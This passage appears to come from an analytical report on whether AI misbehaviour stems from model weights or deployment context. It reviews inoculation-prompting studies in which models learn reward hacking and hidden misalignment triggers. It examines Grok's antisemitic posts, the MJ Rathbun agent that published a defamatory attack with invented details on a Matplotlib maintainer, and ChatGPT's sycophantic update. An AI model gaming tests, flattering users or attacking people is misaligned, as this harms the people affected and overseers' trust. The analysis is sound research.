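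An inoculation prompt has to describe the behaviour. When models were trained on insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors in the code prevented most of the emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, an inoculation prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the answer. For some copies, the training prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on that test. Those copies later wrote correct programs more often and hacked less than copies trained without the instruction.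 With two of the four instructions tried, the model did better than it had before training, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In a test of flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

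The models were trained on the same programs, with or without the instruction, and later tested on the same prompts. The instruction made them behave differently even though it was absent from the tests. The context in which a model learned something is not part of its deployment context. Any effect of that training context is in the weights, so by the definitions used here the effect belongs to model alignment.

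Narrow training can also teach a model when to misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" did so in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Harmless prompts like this had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular format, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt they nearly always did, and they often did even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters".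 Results varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, partly explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the training prompt, though that prompt openly asks for malice, so some of the rise may be plain obedience. Among the many other prompts they tried, the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state like the one it had been in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity of meaning did, with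 correlations of 0.89 and 0.67 respectively. Two prompts that look quite different to a person may therefore be nearly the same context for the model. Kwon and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the internal state causes the misbehaviour.

One way round this might be to tie the bad behaviour to something no customer would type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave where it appears. They then trained the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, misalignment in tests unlike the risky-advice training averaged 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a model that had not first been trained on the documents. But prompts that resembled the rest of the training prompt still brought back some of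 the misalignment, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well. The method also didn't work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in the company's own reinforcement learning experiments. They suggest it might leave fewer triggers there than in their tests because the model learns from answers it wrote itself, usually after reasoning about the request. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. Including full reasoning also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4 per cent in the original version of the experiment to 3.1 per cent. However, Anthropic's reduction of 75 to 90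 per cent was measured without the training prompt, so we can't tell from it what Claude would do if a customer happened to write something similar to that prompt.

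## Grok and MJ Rathbun: two incidents blamed on written instructions

The imaginary company blamed a Python template for its model's vicious answers without trying the template on any other model. Elon Musk's company xAI may have been similarly hasty in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts and xAI blamed three lines of instructions. Seven months later, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer, who traced much of the agent's behaviour to a short file describing its personality. Neither set of instructions asked for anything like what followed, so other models might not have reacted the same way.

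### Sixteen hours of posts

On the social network X, people can tag Grok in a post and get a short public reply. The table gives the main events in US Eastern time.

| Time (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July, 7:01 pm | xAI adds lines to Grok's published system prompt, including one that allows "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
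| 8 July, about 2 am | A software update brings old, discarded instructions back into use |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler |
| 8 July, about 6 pm | xAI stops Grok's public replies, 16 hours after the update |
| 8 July, about 7 pm | xAI says it is deleting posts and has acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it |
| 9 July | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

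The times of the update and the shutdown come from xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Czopek (2025) gives the time of xAI's first response in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The time of the earlier prompt change comes from The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, which adds that xAI may have made other changes without publishing them.

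The best-known exchange began when a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok replied with a remark about the surname. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, according to CBS News. Sixteen members of Congress later complained in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

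To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and identified three of the old lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances and reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

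xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as NDTV's *We deeply apologise* reports. That is probably right about what changed. If xAI's account is accurate, the update left the weights alone, so a change in the weights didn't set off the posts. But it doesn't follow that the weights made no difference. The three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler. Grok must have got that material from the posts it was answering, from its training or from both.

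Two months earlier, in May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about subjects such as baseball and taxes. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. That instruction supplied the subject, so less of the behaviour has to be attributed to the model itself than in the July incident.

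### Too many changes at once

xAI did undo the update, but it made several other changes too. On 8 July it stopped the public replies, deleted posts and announced its new block on hate speech. The Verge found that the "politically incorrect" line had gone from the published prompt by that evening. Grok 4 arrived the next day, and xAI later said that it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system. Any of these could have prevented more such posts.

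The start of the incident is easier to interpret than the end. Early news reports focused on the "politically incorrect" line, the change visible to reporters. That line had been in the published prompt for about 31 hours when the old instructions returned, and the posts that CBS News describes date from the day they returned. This timing is some evidence that the published line was not the whole cause. The line might still have contributed, since both sets of instructions were in force on 8 July and could have strengthened each other. Grok could also have given the same reply to the Steinberg post a day earlier if it had encountered the post then.

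The ablations are potentially much better evidence, because they let xAI change the instructions while keeping the rest of the system the same. But xAI's explanation gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether removing the three lines cut the rate of extremist replies from, say, 5 per cent to zero or only to 3 per cent. They also can't tell how xAI chose the threads it tested.

People at xAI also gave other explanations. The company's first statement, on 8 July, mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", although Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's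 xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). A foundation model is the general model a company builds its products on, so Musk was blaming the weights a few hours after xAI had said they were not the cause.

Musk's remark isn't strong evidence either, because he made it after the switch to Grok 4, while complaining about political slant in both directions and promoting the company's next model. But the remark is a reason not to read xAI's statement as showing that the model didn't contribute to the incident. Grok was trained partly on posts from X, and in June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. The public record doesn't show whether any of this material reached the version of Grok running in July.

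### What X contributed

In a private chat, a model usually responds to one person's messages. On X, Grok responded to threads written by strangers, some of them trolls, under an instruction to match their tone. Its own replies also became part of the thread. If Grok had already joked about a surname and another user tagged it to ask what the joke meant, its input would include that joke as an example of the tone to match. CBS News reports that Grok several times wrote that it had misidentified the person it called Steinberg, then kept making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

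Publicity also attracted people who wanted to see what else Grok would write. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether the rants resulted from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. Both may be true, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread does more damage when many people are writing vile threads. The replies also had a larger audience than those in a private chat, because anyone on X could read them.

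xAI did treat the public account differently. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, people could still use Grok privately after xAI had frozen the account. A comparison of private and public answers from 8 July would be informative if the two services ran the same weights. Many extremist replies in public and almost none in private would implicate the instructions and the threads. But a simple count of complaints wouldn't do, because nobody else sees a private chat unless the user shares it.

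The posts also became part of the context for the next model. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral story that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and shows the fix, a new line in the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of past versions. Replacing the weights had not removed the problem, because the name was now on the web.

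### Giving the same instructions to other models

The most important missing test would give several other models the threads that Grok answered on 8 July, along with the instructions then in force, and repeat this without the three lines. Suppose Grok 3 writes extremist replies to 5 per cent of the threads with the lines and to none without them. If four comparable models also reach about 5 per cent with the lines, the instructions and threads are enough to produce the behaviour in models generally. If the other four stay at zero, the same instructions are harmful only with Grok, and its training is a large part of the explanation. xAI's ablations could not distinguish these possibilities because they tested only Grok.

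The New York Times applied xAI's old system prompts to Grok through the company's API, which lets programmers use a model directly, and asked it 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

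If the reporters used the same weights throughout, this is good evidence that a few lines of instructions can change Grok's politics. The answers on social questions suggest that the instructions had a limited effect, perhaps because of what Grok had learned in training. But the reporters were testing for political slant. They included no hostile threads, didn't try to reproduce the antisemitic posts, and tested only Grok.

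In the previous section's experiments with reckless advice, only some models, including Grok 4.1, copied harmful material when asked to continue in the same style. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post resembles that request, so models may well have differed in how they reacted to xAI's instructions too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments used models newer than Grok 3, the harmful material was bad advice, and the request to copy it was more explicit.

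### An attack by a coding agent

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up part of the library. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* puts the apparent improvement at about 36 per cent. Shambaugh closed the submission because Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the code be involved. The maintainers had also set the task aside for beginners to learn from.

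The account belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. By the next day it had published a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) recounts that the agent had searched his past work and the wider internet for material and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post from the Matplotlib discussion. After the maintainers objected, it published an apology on the same Wednesday, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

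The harm went beyond one unpleasant post. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally when people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh, and had to retract it.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on a computer for long periods. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software inserts this file into the system prompt at the start of each turn, and that the agent can edit the file.

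### The operator and the personality file

The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously some days later. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have given it little guidance beyond telling it to find and fix bugs, blog often and manage its own reminders. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator typically replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

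The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In the AI Incident Database's copy of the operator's statement, one sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, but the wording matters because the question is whether the operator told the agent what to do. The operator says their only response, after the agent passed on the negative reactions, was to tell it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator didn't explain why.

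Shambaugh published the full personality file. It begins by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God!" The file also tells the agent to have strong opinions, to "champion free speech" and not to stand down when it is right. Another instruction is "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Near the end, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file says "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

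An agent with these instructions could plausibly treat a rejection as bullying, but the file doesn't mention attacking anyone, and the attack broke the first part of its only rule. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training. Rathbun's rule might have worked with one model and failed with another, as the safety rule did in the blackmail experiments.

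Nobody has established which model was running. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for it on their websites. A reader of his blog replied that an operator who wanted one would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, not for a smear. Models that refuse a request in a chat also don't always refuse it when running as agents, so the attack could have come from a model that would have refused to write it on its own website.

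The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered SOUL.md or who changed them. Some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound human, while others sound AI-written. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which could have influenced its edits to the file. SOUL.md is part of the deployment context, but if a model wrote the combative lines, that model's tendencies affected the context, as with the instructions that Gringras's models wrote for their workers. Because the operator rotated models, one company's model may have written a line that another company's model acted on.

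### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put a probability on each.

| Explanation | Probability | Some of the evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It worked at all hours, wrote faster than a person could, and later apologised |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent, and waited six days to come forward |
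| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | There was no earlier attack of this kind, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook |

Under the first explanation, the operator may have written the combative file, or the agent may have gradually edited it into that form. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

The activity data offer limited support for the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and that the attack came eight hours in. Software was therefore very likely running the account, but a person could have sent it a message before the attack, which would not appear in GitHub's records. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent to do such things.

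Even if we knew that the agent acted alone, in the sense that nobody ordered this particular post, we wouldn't know whether the model or the context was mainly responsible. A well-aligned model might have written something similar when told that it was a god who must not stand down, or perhaps only a badly aligned one would have. If the operator did order the attack, a different model might have refused.

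According to the operator, the agent could publish to a public website without anyone reading the post first. This part of the context probably mattered whatever the model was. If each post had needed approval, the operator could have stopped this one, but only if they were paying attention and didn't want the attack to happen.

### What the two records allow

| | Grok | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
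| Instructions | xAI quotes three lines and publishes other prompts | An anonymous operator supplied the file, and nobody knows its full history |
| Model | Grok 3 | Unknown, one of several |
| Change before the harm | An update at about 2 am on 8 July | No dated change |
| Reversal | Yes, along with several other changes | None that tests a cause |
| Repetition | Many posts in one day, then xAI's own tests | One attack |

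In Grok's case, an update that restored old instructions probably set off the posts, in a model that could produce them and on a network that exposed it to provocation. It is unknown how much a different model would have helped. Most readers think Rathbun's file made a combative response more likely, but no measurement supports this. The agent also had some version of the file during its other work, and it didn't attack everyone.

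Better records could have gone a long way towards settling both cases. An investigator would need:

- the exact model, version and settings behind each action
- everything the model received as input at that point, including the full system prompt, the thread and any web pages it had read
- every version of the memory and personality files, with a note of who made each change
- the operator's messages, and a list of what the agent could do without approval.

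With these records, someone could restart Rathbun from the moment when Shambaugh closed its submission, inside a sealed copy of GitHub. The first batch of reruns would keep everything the same, to measure how often the attack happens. Later batches would each replace one part, such as the model, the personality file or the operator's habit of telling the agent to respond as it liked. The final batches would replace several parts at once, because a combative personality file may matter only with certain models.

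This would take many runs. If the agent attacks someone after one rejection in 100, 20 reruns have an 82 per cent chance of showing no attack, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires about 300. An investigator who stopped at 20 could wrongly conclude that the published file was fake or that the operator had ordered the attack, when the attack was a rare result of running the agent with that file.

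A rerun also gets harder with time, because companies withdraw old models and a newer model might recognise the now-famous case. People have also tampered with the agent's pages. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the incident, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers thought the likely reason, at least for Claude, was that visitors had filled the pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue. One of them also reported many attempts to hijack any AI that read the pages. A rerun with live web access would therefore test a different context from the one Rathbun faced in February.

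The operator's rotation of models made the agent's behaviour especially hard to investigate, because no company saw all of its activity or holds a complete log. xAI is in a much better position because it controlled the model, the prompt and the public account. If it kept the inputs, it could check its claim by running them on other models. In their letter, the members of Congress asked xAI what tests it had run before its July update and whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism. The answers would help show whether the problem was visible in advance, but the comparison with other models would still be needed.

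### Why counting incidents doesn't settle it

Separating the effect of the model from that of its context is difficult even with a large collection of incidents, because the model involved may be unknown. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and its entry on Rathbun, *Incident 1373* (2026), lists an "Unknown large language model" among the systems involved. Anyone counting incidents by model would have to omit the case or give it a separate category, while anyone counting by type of software would file it under OpenClaw. The software would then get the blame partly because it was easier to identify.

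Reporting is also uneven. Of the six reports in the entry, four are Shambaugh's own blog posts and one is Ars Technica's retraction notice, which leaves The Register's as the only other account. Shambaugh knew what OpenClaw was, recognised his attacker as an agent and had time to write about it that day. He expects the next thousand victims to be less prepared, and many of them may never appear in a database. Grok's posts were also easy to report because they were public and people took screenshots before xAI deleted them. Public networks will therefore look more dangerous than private chats in any collection of reports, even if models behave equally badly in both.

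A database of harm also leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong, because nobody reports them. Suppose it contained ten attacks by coding agents, nine of them by agents with a line like "Don't stand down" in their files. If nine in ten of all coding agents had such a line, and those with and without it did similar work, the line would make no difference to the risk. If only one in ten had it, those agents would be 81 times as likely as the others to attack someone. The ten reports would be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to check the files of agents that had work rejected and didn't attack anyone.

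Finally, the cause recorded for an incident depends on who writes the report. For Grok, a database could list old code, a "politically incorrect" prompt, excessive compliance, poor training data or a lack of testing, and cite a prominent source for each. If companies tend to blame instructions and their critics tend to blame models, a count of causes will partly measure who wrote the most reports. The AI Incident Database also files similar events as "variants" of the first one reported if they have the same causes, harms and AI system. To add a variant of Rathbun's attack, an editor would have to judge that both events had the same cause, although nobody has established what caused the original.

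## ChatGPT's flattering update and users in distress

In April 2025, ten weeks before Grok praised Hitler, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and the same people, using much the same product, began to get gushing praise. In Grok's case, xAI said that old instructions had changed its behaviour while the model stayed the same. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appears to say it is "proud" of someone for deciding to come off their medication. In another case, it seems to have reassured a user who had saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats.

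This was sycophancy, the tendency that Gringras measured with multiple-choice questions, in a product that 500 million people were using each week.

### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt in response to what it had seen. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

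The update involved new post-training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

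For example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the frank reply wins by 8.8 to 7.8. If they count for half as much, the flattering reply wins by 10.5 to 10. Training now favours flattery only because user ratings count for more, since the replies and their scores are the same in both cases.

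OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The same focus helps explain why testing missed it. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but testing whether users like a model will not reveal that it flatters them too much. The company's other tests also looked good, though none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

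### The prompt that people suspected first

ChatGPT's system prompt at the time included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", which resembles the tone instruction that xAI blamed for Grok's posts. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, initially blamed this prompt for the sycophancy but later added a correction. OpenAI had said that the line wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The replacement prompt told ChatGPT to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but this was a stopgap until OpenAI restored the old model.

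The case for blaming the model is therefore stronger here than the case for blaming the prompt was with Grok. The behaviour appeared when OpenAI changed the weights, and OpenAI dealt with it by changing them back. But OpenAI published no rates of sycophantic replies before, during and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the Sunday prompt reduced sycophancy before the rollback began. The old line about matching the user's vibe could also have had a worse effect on a model newly trained to please. Running both versions of the model with and without that line would show whether it did.

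### From percentages to people

In the April episode, the model changed while the users stayed roughly the same. To find out what users contribute, we need to compare different people using similar models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive gave in early October 2025, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026).

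| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. They are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose only 0.03 per cent of users, or 240,000 people, really showed signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI's system found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,500 other users, it would flag another 320,000 people. OpenAI would then report the same 0.07 per cent, although more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

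### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider range of problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. They could rarely tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

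The study also measured four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. The table gives the rates of severe cases, taken from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the rater looked for | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user leaves moral questions to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
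| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: dependency | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: deference to authority | The user submits to Claude completely | 1 in 3,900 |

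The potential for disempowerment generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor. It also depended on the subject: about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. About 60 per cent of all the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so much of this variation probably came from users and what they wanted to discuss. However, the same rater judged both the user's vulnerability and the potential for disempowerment from the same transcript, so a conversation could have scored high on both just because it sounded alarming.

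Anthropic concludes that sycophancy can't fully explain these patterns, because users often ask Claude to decide for them and accept the answer with little resistance. That is a fair point about context, but the model also contributes. When someone asks whether to leave their partner, training affects whether Claude gives a verdict or helps them think it through.

The researchers found signs of actual harm less often, and they couldn't confirm it. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to the same conversation to report that the advice went badly.

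### How users' tastes get into the weights

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

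OpenAI had added this kind of rating to its training in April. Users are part of the deployment context, but once a company trains on their ratings, their preferences influence the next model's weights. A model could therefore be sycophantic because of what earlier users liked. By the definitions used here, that is a model alignment problem that originated in an earlier deployment.

Training on ratings doesn't necessarily have this result. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and helps train other models. It was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses.

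Among the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. The new models may have been responsible, but the increase took several months, and users also became more likely to reveal that they were vulnerable. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models might also have led to fewer complaints about simple mistakes, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

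### Why distress among users doesn't show harm

People in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 adults in a town are in crisis one week, and chatbots have no effect on anyone's mental health. If 30 per cent of the people in crisis use a chatbot and 10 per cent of the other adults do, about 0.3 per cent of users will be in crisis, compared with 0.08 per cent of non-users. Users will be almost four times as likely to be in crisis, even though chatbots caused none of the crises.

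OpenAI gives no matching rate for people who don't use ChatGPT, so its percentages lack even this comparison. The figures are equally compatible with chatbots harming some people and helping others. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because no one has yet shown that chatbots cause it.

Following people over time helps, but doesn't solve the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But the users chose how much to use the service. Someone whose friends had moved away might have both become unhappy and turned to a chatbot because of it. The study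 corrected statistically for the 63 per cent who dropped out, but no correction is certain to account for everything that made people leave.

### Assigning people to chatbots at random

Random assignment removes self-selection. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

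The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This part of the study wasn't randomised. Participants chose how long to chat, and a bad month might have led someone to chat more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

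The random assignments had small, mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, but these advantages faded with heavier use. The voices also led people to chat for longer, so adjusting for time spent could hide some of the voices' effect.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to comparing model and context directly. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes each weekday to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers made these versions by altering the model's internal signals. This is more like changing the model than changing its prompt, and participants couldn't easily undo it by asking for a different tone.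 The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of their earlier chats.

The table shows the average effects. All but the last row use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm model instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
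| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The model's warmth influenced whether people felt understood more than the topic did, but the topic had more influence on how much they relied on the model. The two also seemed to reinforce each other. Over the month, some participants came to like the AI less but became sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Warm models and emotional topics each produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and together they produced one for every 11.

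Neither change had much effect on emotional health. People assigned to emotional topics were slightly worse off than those assigned to politics, but no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful rather than done direct harm. This is tentative because they didn't randomly assign people between the emotional-topics group and the group who talked to the AI once.

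Other trials suggest that the type of chatbot matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five experiments. In one, which lasted three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app designed to improve well-being. After six weeks, its users were in a somewhat better mood than a control group, and their loneliness had fallen faster. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a third trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played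 word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming.

Trials of this size can't rule out rare but severe harm. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in one person in a thousand, there would be 800,000 cases among 800 million users, but a trial like Kirk's would contain only about two, too few to affect its averages.

### The same messages sent to newer models

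Researchers don't need to know how often chatbots cause harm to check whether newer models respond better to the same people. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 after consulting more than 170 clinicians. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 93 per cent in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51 to 98 per cent in those with signs of emotional reliance.

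These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller drop in undesirable replies, of 39 to 52 per cent. OpenAI also estimates, partly from real use, that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65 to 80 per cent in several areas. But it had meanwhile begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks, so these product changes may have contributed to the fall.

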